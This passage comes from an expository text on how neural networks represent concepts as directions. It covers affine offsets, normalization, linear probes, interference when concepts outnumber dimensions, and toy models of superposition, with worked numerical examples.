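Activation vectors may also include a constant vector c that is the same for every text, so that x = c + Az. This adds b_i · c to each reading. If c = (10, −2), the cat and happy text has the activation vector (15, 2), and the readings are 13.5 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 5. Subtracting c from x before taking dot products corrects both readings.

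*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that most work on linear representations had not made clear whether it allowed such a constant. Steering methods that assumed no constant sometimes made a model produce nonsense, while a version that allowed one steered it successfully.

The difficulty is finding c. Researchers usually subtract the average activation vector over some set of texts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) note in *Pretty Linear Liars* that fitting a probe with a constant term is equivalent to subtracting the averages of both the activations and the target. But the average activation vector includes every concept at its average magnitude as well as c. If cat has an average magnitude of 0.5, a text without cats reads −0.5 after the subtraction, and a reading of zero means the average amount of cat rather than none. Comparing two texts avoids the problem, because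 c cancels when we subtract one activation vector from the other.

### Normalization

Transformer layers usually read a normalized copy of the residual stream. LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that this is the same as removing the vector's component along (1, 1, ..., 1) and rescaling the rest to length √d. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, only rescales. Both methods then apply learned adjustments to each entry, but these are the same for every text, so a researcher can account for them.

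The rescaling is harder to undo because it differs from text to text. The vector (5, 4) has length 6.4, so RMSNorm multiplies it by √2/6.4 ≈ 0.22, and the readings for cat and happy fall from 2 and 5 to 0.44 and 1.10. Happy is still 2.5 times as strong as cat, but the normalized vector doesn't preserve their original scale, since a text with magnitudes 4 and 10 would produce the same vector.

A concept's normalized reading also depends on the other concepts' magnitudes. If happy rises from 5 to 10 while cat stays at 2, the activation vector becomes (8, 8), the multiplier falls to 0.125, and cat's reading drops from 0.44 to 0.25. Vompa notes that the rescaling multiplies signal and interference by the same factor, so comparisons within one text remain valid. Comparisons between texts or against a fixed threshold may be invalid.

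A researcher can avoid this by reading the stream before normalization or by recording its length. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) makes the same point about vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To rebuild a vector after subtracting the mean and rescaling, one needs the mean, the direction and the original length. But the model's next layer receives only the normalized copy, so the relative magnitudes may be more useful for predicting what that layer will do.

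The length of activation vectors varies enough for this to matter. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and found that activation vectors grow longer from layer to layer, with large differences between tokens. Normalization reduced the spread in length by a factor of 10 to 100. The direction that LayerNorm deletes seems to matter less, because activation vectors had almost no component along it on average in all seven models, including the two that use RMSNorm and so keep that direction.

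### Probes fitted to labeled examples

So far we have assumed that we already have the dictionary. In practice, researchers often start from texts labeled for one concept and fit a probe to them. The simplest method takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. A common alternative is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the label.

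If other concepts vary independently of the label, they cancel in the difference between averages, which then estimates the representation vector. Logistic regression learns to cancel whatever else varies, so its vector tilts away from the representation vector and toward a probe vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this tilt as a weakness for finding the direction along which a model represents truth. The tilt is useful for reading a concept's magnitude, and the paper itself adds one by multiplying the difference between averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each group. In the cat and happy example, this multiplication gives a vector along (1, −0.75) when there is little noise, and one closer to a_cat when there is more.

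The paper also tested whether adding the directions to activations for false statements changed a model's answers. It scored how far the answer moved toward "true", from 0 for no effect to 1 for the answer a true statement would get. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference between averages scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression only 0.13, though the two had similar accuracy as classifiers. The gap nearly disappeared in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

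Brain researchers met the same problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on a decoder's weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), which subtract the heartbeat, so the second sensor's weight is as large as the first's even though it records none of the signal. In another example, the best decoder gives an uninformative sensor twice as much weight as the informative one, which raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

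Haufe and colleagues also showed how to recover the signal's own pattern from the decoder's weights, by computing the covariance of each entry of x with the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the signal itself. It varies with the first sensor but not with the second, so the covariances are proportional to (1, 0), the signal's true representation vector. This method assumes that the rest of the data is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. If the heart beat faster whenever the signal was strong, the second sensor would appear to carry the signal.

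Concepts in text are often correlated in this way. Suppose cat has magnitude 1 in texts about cats and 0 in others, while happy averages 3 in the cat texts and 1 in the others. The difference between the averages is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). This vector is meant to represent cat, but it is closer to a_happy (17 degrees away) than to a_cat (36 degrees away).

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in GPT-2. Probes were trained to tell singular subjects from plural ones, but 95% of the singular examples were simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones contained an extra clause. A probe based on the difference between the singular and plural averages was 93.3% accurate on new examples with the same imbalance. Its accuracy fell to 50% when number and phrase type were unrelated, and to 6% when the imbalance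 was reversed. A probe that detected only the extra clause would have scored 95%, 50% and 5% on these tests. The paper's own method also uses labels for phrase type, and the part of its probe shared by both types still reached 84.5% in the reversed case.

Regression can separate concepts, but only those that someone has labeled. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) labels images for 256 concepts and estimates all the representation vectors in a single regression, so that each vector reflects one concept with the others held fixed. On the same image vectors, this reduced the typical overlap between directions from 0.171 to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent overlap came from concepts occurring together. The full method, which also trains the image vectors to separate the concepts, detected concepts slightly less well than simple averages did (0.868 against 0.907, where 0.5 is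 chance). An airplane direction found by averaging can also respond to sky, which helps detection but makes the reading a poor measure of how much airplane is in the image.

Fitting the probe adds another source of noise. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years to 8,000 activation vectors from Llama-2-7B, each with 4,096 entries. They analyzed the fit by splitting the activations into principal components, which are orthogonal directions chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Along each component, ordinary least squares sets the weight to the covariance with birth year divided by the variance. If the activations barely vary along a component, even a tiny chance covariance produces a large weight. Ridge regression, which penalizes long probe vectors, prevents such large weights by adding a constant to the divisor. When the team fitted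 on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on the test data, while the penalized probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

The team also took people born in different decades and swapped the parts of their activation vectors that lie along each probe. Swaps along the unpenalized probe left the model's predicted decade almost unchanged, while swaps along the penalized one roughly halved the error relative to the intended decade. The team takes the first result as a sign that the model does not use the unpenalized probe's direction. But the test is a better check of a writing direction than of a reading direction, and a probe vector that reads a concept exactly could fail it when concepts overlap. In a second, much smaller model, the unpenalized probe also had no effect on the output, but its reading error on new data was less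 than a tenth of the penalized probe's.

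## Interference when concepts outnumber dimensions

A language model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries probably has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts. When the number of concepts m is greater than the number of dimensions d, the exact probe vectors of the previous section cannot exist for the whole dictionary, so some readings must contain errors. The size of these errors depends on how much the representation vectors overlap and how many concepts are active at once.

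### Why exact reading fails

Suppose we choose a probe vector for each of the m concepts and make these vectors the columns of a matrix B. The m readings are then Bᵀx = BᵀAz. They equal z for every z only if BᵀA is the m-by-m identity matrix.

Each column of BᵀA is a weighted sum of the d columns of Bᵀ, so BᵀA has at most d linearly independent columns (that is, its *rank* is at most d). The m × m identity matrix has m independent columns, so BᵀA cannot equal it when m is greater than d, whatever probe vectors we choose.

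At least one column of BᵀA must therefore be wrong. Column j lists the readings when concept j is active alone at magnitude 1. So linear reading fails for at least one concept even when it is the only one active, because either its own reading isn't 1 or an absent concept's reading isn't 0.

When m is greater than d, no reader, linear or nonlinear, can determine the magnitudes from x alone. The representation vectors are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. Adding those weights to the magnitudes changes z but not x. This is why the tennis headline and the story about the young prince have the same vector. When two sets of magnitudes give the same x, a nonlinear reader may still be able to rule one out, for example because it includes a negative magnitude or too many active concepts. A linear reader can't do this, because it applies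 the same weights to every text.

### Three concepts in a plane

The errors are easiest to see with three vectors of length 1 in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use these vectors to represent colors:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. Let each vector serve as its own probe vector.

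If red has magnitude 2 and the other colors are absent, then z = (2, 0, 0) and x = (2, 0). The readings for red, green and blue are (2, −1, −1). The reading for red is correct, but the other two should be 0. If magnitudes can't be negative, we can apply ReLU to the readings, which gives (2, 0, 0). This works whenever only one color is present, whatever its magnitude.

If red and green both have magnitude 2, then x = (1, 1.73) and the readings are (1, 1, −2). ReLU changes the blue reading to 0, which is correct, but the red and green readings are still half the true magnitudes. Doubling all the readings would correct them for this text but make them wrong for the previous one.

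If all three colors have magnitude 2, their vectors cancel and x = (0, 0), the same as for a text with no color. Adding the same amount to all three magnitudes never changes x, so a dark red with magnitudes (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with magnitudes (1, 2/3, 2/3).

Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the vector does determine the magnitudes if at most two colors can be active and none can be negative. Under those conditions, (1, 1.73) can only mean red at 2 and green at 2. Dot products followed by ReLU do not recover these magnitudes, but other methods can, by searching for a combination with few active concepts.

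### What goes into a reading

As in the previous section, the reading of concept i is the sum of every concept's magnitude z_j multiplied by b_i · a_j. If every representation vector has length 1 and is its own probe vector, concept i's own term is simply z_i, so

reading of concept i = z_i + the sum over all j ≠ i of (a_i · a_j) z_j.

The reading for concept i is its true magnitude plus the sum of every other concept's magnitude multiplied by its overlap with concept i. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the true magnitude the signal and the rest cross-talk. A positive overlap raises the reading and a negative one lowers it. In the text with red and green, the reading for red is 2 + (−0.5) × 2 + (−0.5) × 0 = 1.

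Interference causes false readings of absent concepts and distorts readings of present ones. Vompa analyzes the two separately, because an absent concept receives interference from all k active concepts and a present one only from the other k − 1. So when only one concept is active, as with red alone, its own reading is correct and every error is a false reading of an absent concept. Absent concepts also far outnumber present ones. If 100 out of 100,000 concepts are active, the other 99,900 can each give a false reading.

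ReLU removes a false reading only if it is negative. To remove small positive ones as well, a network can subtract a constant from each reading before applying ReLU. Elhage and colleagues describe this subtraction as a negative bias. It removes small false readings, but it also lowers the readings of concepts that are present.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with 50 concepts in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. Six concepts are active at magnitude 1, so an absent concept's reading can be at most 6/7. In their example, all six active concepts have higher readings than that, so subtracting 6/7 and applying ReLU leaves only those six. Multiplying by 7/3 then brings their readings back to around 1. But this depends on which six are active. If one of them has negative overlaps with the other five, its reading is 1 − 5/7 = 2/7, and ReLU sets it to zero after the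 subtraction.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Directions chosen at random in thousands of dimensions have very small overlaps, whereas three vectors in a plane always include a pair with a large overlap. Suppose we build each d-dimensional representation vector by tossing a coin for every entry and writing 1/√d for heads or −1/√d for tails. The squared entries add up to 1, so the vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d. Most of these terms cancel, and since a sum of d random signs has a typical size of √d, the dot product has a typical size of √d/d = 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

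Garg and colleagues use vectors of this kind to show how many directions can be nearly orthogonal at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that two of them overlap by more than some limit μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A set of m vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds the limit is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is no greater than 1, some set of m vectors must stay within the limit. This holds for m up to e^(dμ²/4), so at least that many directions can fit.

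A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions if the cosine similarity between any two is limited to 0.1. Raising the limit to 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷. Keeping the limit at 0.1 and doubling the number of dimensions allows about 780 million, because the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) generalizes this idea. It states that we can map any m points into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to log m while keeping all the distances between them nearly the same. If the points are the origin and the tips of m orthogonal unit vectors, the mapped vectors still have lengths close to 1 and angles close to 90 degrees, so m nearly orthogonal vectors fit in far fewer than m dimensions.

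Both results are about pairs of vectors. Shi and colleagues warn that keeping every pair well separated does not guarantee that we can recover the vectors from their sum. For example, the three color vectors are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero.

### The smallest possible overlap

A careful arrangement can reduce the largest overlap, but only to a certain point. For m vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

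√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

This is the Welch bound. *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014) notes that Rankin stated it for real numbers before Welch stated it for complex ones. For three vectors in two dimensions, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, so the color vectors meet it exactly.

Shi and colleagues start their proof with AᵀA, the matrix of all the overlaps, which has 1s on its diagonal. This matrix has m eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors in m particular directions. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m. At most d of them are nonzero, because the rank is at most d, so the sum of their squares is smallest when d of them equal m/d. That minimum is m²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀA, and the diagonal contributes m to it, so the squared overlaps add up to at least m²/d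 − m. Dividing by the m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal gives an average squared overlap of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest squared overlap is at least as large as the average. For the colors, the minimum total is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, and they reach it, because the squares of the six overlaps are 0.25 each.

A set of vectors can meet the bound only if all its overlaps are the same size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the largest such set at about d²/2 vectors. When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of random directions. Careful arrangement therefore only slightly reduces the typical overlap, but it can prevent unusually large overlaps. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the five billion overlaps would be about 0.1, more than six times the bound.

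*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same minimum applies to the average squared interference even when the probe vectors differ from the representation vectors, as long as each probe vector reads its own concept at full strength. Shortening the probe vectors reduces the interference and the signal by the same factor.

Borobia and colleagues also computed how close real sets of directions come to this minimum. They used 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP blocks of one language model, with 576 to 4,096 dimensions. Even with the best probe vectors, the average squared interference in all 40 exceeded the minimum, by 0.6% to 20%. Equally large sets of random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum.

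The excess interference seems to come mainly from what the model learned, which leaves some directions more crowded than others, rather than from how the autoencoders were trained. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights had an average squared interference only 0.4% to 0.7% above the minimum, and were closer to it than those trained on the real model at all ten layers compared. But a set of directions can reach the minimum and still be useless. This happens when two copies of the same orthogonal directions represent different concepts, because concepts that share a direction cannot be told apart.

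### Why sparsity matters

With an overlap of 0.016, one other concept at magnitude 1 changes a reading by only 0.016. The contributions of many active concepts add up, though they partly cancel if their signs are random. With 100 other concepts active at magnitude 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a typical size of √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. For k such concepts in d dimensions, the typical size is √(k/d), so 1,000 active concepts produce interference of about 0.5, and 4,096 produce interference as large as the signal. The total number of concepts in the dictionary does not affect the interference, because absent concepts contribute nothing.

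The assumption of random signs matters because the interference would be 1.6 if all 100 overlaps had the same sign. In *Model Selection*, Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009) measure how well overlaps cancel. They average each vector's overlaps with all the others, keeping the signs, and then take the largest average, ignoring its sign. For the color vectors this is 0.5, as large as the overlaps, because the overlaps are all negative and can't cancel.

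Overlaps in language models may not cancel out well, because related concepts often have similar directions and occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". The overlap helps when a text involves both, but a text about Christmas in July may produce a false reading for December.

The size of the dictionary also matters, since every absent concept is another chance for a large false reading. Suppose there are 100,000 concepts with random directions, 100 of them are active at magnitude 1, and we list every concept whose reading is above 0.5. If the interference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.16, the list will contain nearly all of the 100 active concepts and about 70 absent ones. With only 10 active concepts, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about three, to 0.05, and we would expect no false entries.

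This benefit requires the threshold of 0.5. Shi and colleagues show that for m concepts in d dimensions, if the magnitudes are uncorrelated and vary equally, even the best linear reader leaves at least (m − d)/m of their total variance unexplained. This is a third for the colors and 96% for 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. Sparsity doesn't reduce this fraction. A rare concept has magnitude 0 on almost every text, so its magnitude varies little, and making all concepts rarer reduces that variance and the interference in the same proportion. A threshold or ReLU helps by setting small false readings to zero on the many texts where the concept is absent.

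The same survey works through the simplest case, in which two concepts share one dimension. The first adds 1 to the activation, the second subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. The best linear reader explains exactly half of each concept's variance, whatever p is. A reader with ReLU treats positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second, so it is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². The ReLU reader explains 89% of each concept's variance when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01.

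The network could instead store only the first concept and always read the second as absent. Its total squared error would average p, compared with 2p² when the concepts share the dimension. At p = 0.1, these errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, so training on rare concepts can favor sharing despite the interference.

### Weak concepts disappear first

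The interference in a concept's reading depends on the magnitudes of the other concepts, so an error that hardly matters for a strong concept can hide a weak one. If red has magnitude 3, green has magnitude 1 and blue is absent, the readings are (2.5, −0.5, −2). After ReLU, red reads 2.5 instead of 3, and green reads 0 instead of 1. When blue is absent, green's reading is positive only if its magnitude is more than half of red's. Doubling the magnitudes to 6 and 2 doubles every reading, so green still reads 0 after ReLU.

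In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts, typical interference of 0.16 is a 16% error for a concept at magnitude 1, but it exceeds the signal from a concept at magnitude 0.1. The highest false reading among the 100,000 concepts would be about 0.67, so even a concept at magnitude 0.5 would usually have a lower reading than some absent ones. A single concept at magnitude 10 adds interference of about 10 × 0.016 = 0.16, as much as the 100 concepts at magnitude 1 together.

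A threshold separates present concepts from absent ones only if the weakest present concept reads higher than every absent one. Bajwa and colleagues studied a method that takes all the dot products and keeps those above a threshold. They proved that it finds exactly the right concepts for almost every random choice of k active ones, provided that k is not too large and the overlaps cancel well enough. When z has length 1 and there is no noise, the guarantee also requires the smallest active magnitude to exceed 96√(2 ln m) times the largest overlap.

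The factor of 96 makes this guarantee useless at the scale of the example. Even if every overlap were as small as 0.016, the smallest magnitude would have to be above 7, but no entry of a vector of length 1 can exceed 1. The guarantee is more informative about how the required magnitude changes with m and d. Doubling the number of concepts from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the required magnitude by only about 3% if the largest overlap stays the same. Halving the required magnitude means halving the largest overlap, which takes about four times as many dimensions.

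## How small trained networks arrange too many concepts

In the examples so far, we chose the representation vectors by hand. A real network gets its vectors from training, which may arrange them differently or leave some concepts out. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied what training does by building networks small enough to inspect completely and training them on made-up concepts whose magnitudes they knew.

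### The 2022 experiment

The network takes a list of m magnitudes, z, compresses it to d numbers and then rebuilds the list. The compression is the weighted sum x = Az, so every concept has a representation vector. To rebuild the list, the network takes the dot product of x with each representation vector, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU:

rebuilt z = ReLU(AᵀAz + β).

Here β is the list of biases, one per concept. (The paper writes W for A and b for β.) Each representation vector is also its own probe vector. Training adjusts A and β to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original.

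The made-up data have two settings. *Sparsity*, S, is the probability that a concept is absent from an input. When a concept is present, its magnitude is a random number between 0 and 1. *Importance*, I_i, is the weight that errors on concept i carry in training, which minimizes the average of

I_1 (z_1 − rebuilt z_1)² + ... + I_m (z_m − rebuilt z_m)².

Importance stands in for the fact that some concepts improve a real model's predictions more than others.

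The first experiment used 20 concepts and 5 dimensions, with each concept 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without ReLU gave each of the five most important concepts its own dimension and ignored the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when every concept was always present. As concepts became rarer, the ReLU network represented more of them by letting their vectors overlap. The less important concepts started sharing dimensions first, in pairs whose vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. When concepts were very rare, all of them shared dimensions, some overlaps were positive, and the biases became negative. A larger network with 80 concepts and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

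The stages are clearest when a network has five concepts to fit in two dimensions. If all five are always present, the network gives the two most important concepts vectors at right angles and drops the other three. If each is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs of opposite vectors and drops the fifth. If each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, and their vectors form a pentagon.

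### Why ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

The training error of the network without ReLU behaves like the sum of two parts. The first is the error from leaving concepts out, which is I_i (1 − |a_i|²)² for each concept i, where I_i is the concept's importance and |a_i| is the length of its vector. The second is the error from interference, which is I_j (a_i · a_j)² for each concept i that disturbs another concept j. If two concepts of importance 1 share one dimension as an opposite pair, neither is left out but each disturbs the other, so the error is 1 + 1 = 2. Dropping one concept gives an error of only 1, so the linear network does better to drop one.

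ReLU changes the second part of the loss. When concept i is active alone at magnitude 1, its effect on concept j adds I_j ReLU(a_i · a_j + β_j)² to the loss. A negative overlap adds nothing, and neither does a small positive one if the bias is negative enough. An opposite pair therefore adds nothing to this part as long as its members do not occur together. Sparse concepts rarely occur together. If each of 20 concepts is present 1% of the time, 16.5% of inputs contain exactly one concept and only 1.7% contain two or more.

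### Abrupt changes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two concepts and one dimension to find out when a network represents an extra concept. They varied the sparsity of both concepts and made the second between 0.1 and 10 times as important as the first. The networks either dropped the second concept, represented it in the direction opposite the first, or gave it the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Each arrangement's error changes smoothly with sparsity and relative importance, but the best arrangement switches where two error curves cross.

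Several outside researchers repeated the experiments, and the paper includes their comments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-concept case exactly, ignoring biases, and found that one of the boundaries is gradual. He also found a fourth outcome: when both concepts are important and common, their vectors can point in the same direction, each with a length of about 0.7, so the network mixes them up even though they occur independently. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions.

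When each concept is present 5% of the time and all are equally important, the five vectors form a regular pentagon. If one concept becomes more common, the other four vectors move away from its vector, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon suddenly collapses into two opposite pairs and the rare concept loses its vector. Training often gets stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the team had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

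### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each concept has to itself with the *dimensionality*

D_i = |a_i|² / [(â_i · a_1)² + ... + (â_i · a_m)²],

where â_i is a_i scaled to length 1. The sum includes concept i itself. If all vectors have length 1, a concept that is orthogonal to the rest has D = 1/1 = 1, and a member of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each concept in the pentagon has overlaps of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares add up to 2.5, including its own 1, so D = 2/5, which is two dimensions divided among five concepts.

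In networks trained with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity, the concepts' dimensionalities clustered at five values rather than falling smoothly as more concepts crowded in: 3/4 (four concepts in a tetrahedron), 2/3 (three in a triangle), 1/2 (two in an opposite pair), 2/5 (five in a pentagon) and 3/8 (eight in a square antiprism, a twisted cube). The average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the networks kept using opposite pairs.

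The 30 dimensions therefore hold many small shapes instead of one large one. The shapes lie at right angles to each other, so a concept can interfere only with the few others in its own shape. For example, five concepts that share three dimensions split them unevenly. Three form a triangle and get 2/3 of a dimension each, and the other two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis and get 1/2 each.

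*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this pattern. The concepts' dimensionalities can add up to at most d, and the paper proves that when the total reaches d, the concepts must divide into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, with each group spread evenly over its own subspace. The theorem allows large groups as well as small ones, so it does not by itself explain why ReLU networks tend to form pairs and pentagons. Shi and colleagues describe a related network, trained with a different error, that often forms one large group instead. They also warn that dimensionality measures only how the vectors are arranged, not how accurately the magnitudes can be read.

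### What a threshold does to magnitudes

In a pentagon arrangement, five concepts are represented by vectors of length 1, each 72 degrees from its neighbors. If only one concept is active, at magnitude 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors' readings are 0.31, and the other two readings are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.31.

A bias of −0.31 removes these as well, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Multiplying every reading by 1.447 (1/0.69) brings the correct one back to 1. The toy network has no separate multiplier, but it can get the same effect by lengthening its representation vectors to about 1.2 and using a bias of −0.45, because a vector's length multiplies the reading twice, once when the network adds the concept and once when it reads it. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained pentagons have vectors longer than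 1 and slightly negative biases for this reason.

A bias of −0.31 and a multiplier of 1.447 now give the exact result for one concept at magnitude 1. The table shows the results of the same settings for other inputs.

| Active concepts | Reading of each active concept | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| One at magnitude 1 | 1 | none |
| One at magnitude 2 | 2.45 | 0.45 on each neighbor |
| One at magnitude 0.5 | 0.28 | none |
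| One at magnitude 0.3 | 0 | none |
| Two neighbors at magnitude 1 | 1.45 | none |
| Two non-neighbors at magnitude 1 | 0 | 0.45 on the concept between them |

At magnitude 2, the interference doubles but the bias stays the same, so half of the interference gets through. A bias of −0.62 would set the neighbors' readings to zero and return exactly 2 for the active concept, but a concept at magnitude 1 would read only 0.55. No fixed bias works for both magnitudes, because the right bias depends on the magnitudes being read.

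The last two rows show what happens when concepts occur together. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates interference with two active neighbors, each of which raises the other's plain dot product from 1 to 1.31. The bias subtracts the extra 0.31, but the multiplier then raises the result to 1.45. The outcome is worse with two active non-neighbors, because both disappear from the readings and the only positive reading is for an absent concept. Training leaves these errors in place because they are rare in the training data. The same reader would make many more of them on inputs with more active concepts, or stronger ones.

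### Ten thousand concepts

A pentagon has only two dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in a language model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally common and equally important concepts, with an average of 50 active at once, and varied the number of dimensions.

In narrow networks, the concepts still split into two groups. One group had vectors of nearly equal length and the other had vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two. Even these networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions. Each concept was still either represented or not, as in the small networks, but the proportion represented rose continuously with the number of dimensions, until it reached all 10,000.

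Leaving a concept out adds the same amount to the loss at any width, whereas the interference from including it shrinks as dimensions are added. By comparing the two, Guo and colleagues predict that every concept gets a vector once the number of dimensions, d, passes a value proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the total number of concepts and k is the average number active at once. For 50 active concepts out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, though the threshold also depends on a constant factor. Experiments with different values of k agreed with the prediction.

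The error also scales differently on the two sides of this point. Below it, most of the error comes from missing concepts, so the error grows in proportion to k and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Above it, the error comes from interference, which has a variance of around k/d for each of the k active concepts. The total error therefore grows roughly as k²/d, and doubling the number of dimensions halves it. When some concepts are more common than others, the network gives vectors to the common ones first and needs more dimensions before it includes every concept.

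### Concepts that occur together

The experiments so far used concepts that occur independently of each other, which real concepts don't. Elhage and colleagues also tested how networks arrange concepts whose occurrences are correlated. Concepts that never occur together tend to take opposite directions, where their interference is harmless, while concepts that always occur together tend to be orthogonal. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten concepts that always occur together, the vectors within each group were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between vectors from different groups.

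If there is no room for that, concepts that occur together point in similar directions, so they raise each other's readings. With still less room, two such concepts merge into a single direction. The network then records roughly the sum of their magnitudes and loses the difference, so a reader can tell that the pair is present but not how much of each.

Prieto and colleagues studied this with the correlations of real text, using the earlier network that compresses lists of words from Wikipedia passages. It has the same ReLU design as the 2022 network, with 10,000 common words as its concepts. They found that interference often helps, as in the earlier example of "December" and "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel, which prevents a false reading of "Christmas".

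The network can rely heavily on other words in a passage to reconstruct "Beatles". It barely reconstructs the word when nothing else is in the input. It does much better in real passages, and the other words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". For example, suppose the vector for "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.6, the vectors for "Lennon" and "McCartney" each overlap with it by 0.4, and the bias is −0.6. The reading for "Beatles" is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 when the word appears alone, and 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.8 when both surnames appear with it. If the surnames appear without "Beatles", the reading is only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

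This makes the reading more accurate on typical text but changes what it measures. In the example, the same word at the same magnitude gets a reading of 0 or 0.8 depending on its neighbors. The reading is partly inferred from context, so it may be wrong when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar setting.

Correlations also help linear readers. The previous section's limit on how much variance a linear reader can explain assumed uncorrelated magnitudes. If magnitudes rise and fall together, they vary in fewer independent ways, so fewer dimensions can record most of the variation. In the Wikipedia network, a linear reader explained 98% of the variance in the months, although no two months were orthogonal. But a linear reader did not work this well for most words. In a network with 800 dimensions, it could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most common words, while another 4,073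 words reached that level only with a nonlinear reader.

Networks tend to use helpful interference rather than the opposite pairs of the 2022 experiment when they have very few dimensions or are trained with *weight decay*, a common method that penalizes large weights. A network given twelve concepts whose correlations form a cycle arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and orthogonally when it had twelve. Weight decay favors recording only the d main patterns of variation, which takes a total squared length of d, over giving each of m concepts its own vector of length 1, which takes a total of m. Related words formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a network with 800, but adding weight decay restored them. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which Prieto and colleagues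 suggest could explain why related concepts cluster in them.

### Overlap and error in language models

As language models get larger, their prediction errors shrink along a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, proposes that shrinking overlaps between concepts account for part of this curve. The team used the toy network again, but made some concepts more frequent than others and adjusted the weight decay to control how many concepts shared dimensions.

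When few concepts shared dimensions, the error came from the concepts without vectors, so the benefit of adding dimensions depended on how common those concepts were. When all the concepts had vectors, the error fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of concept frequencies. It did so because the squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlaps between vectors, which average about 1/d. This rule does not hold if frequencies fall very steeply from common concepts to rare ones, because the error then depends mainly on the rare concepts, which have larger overlaps.

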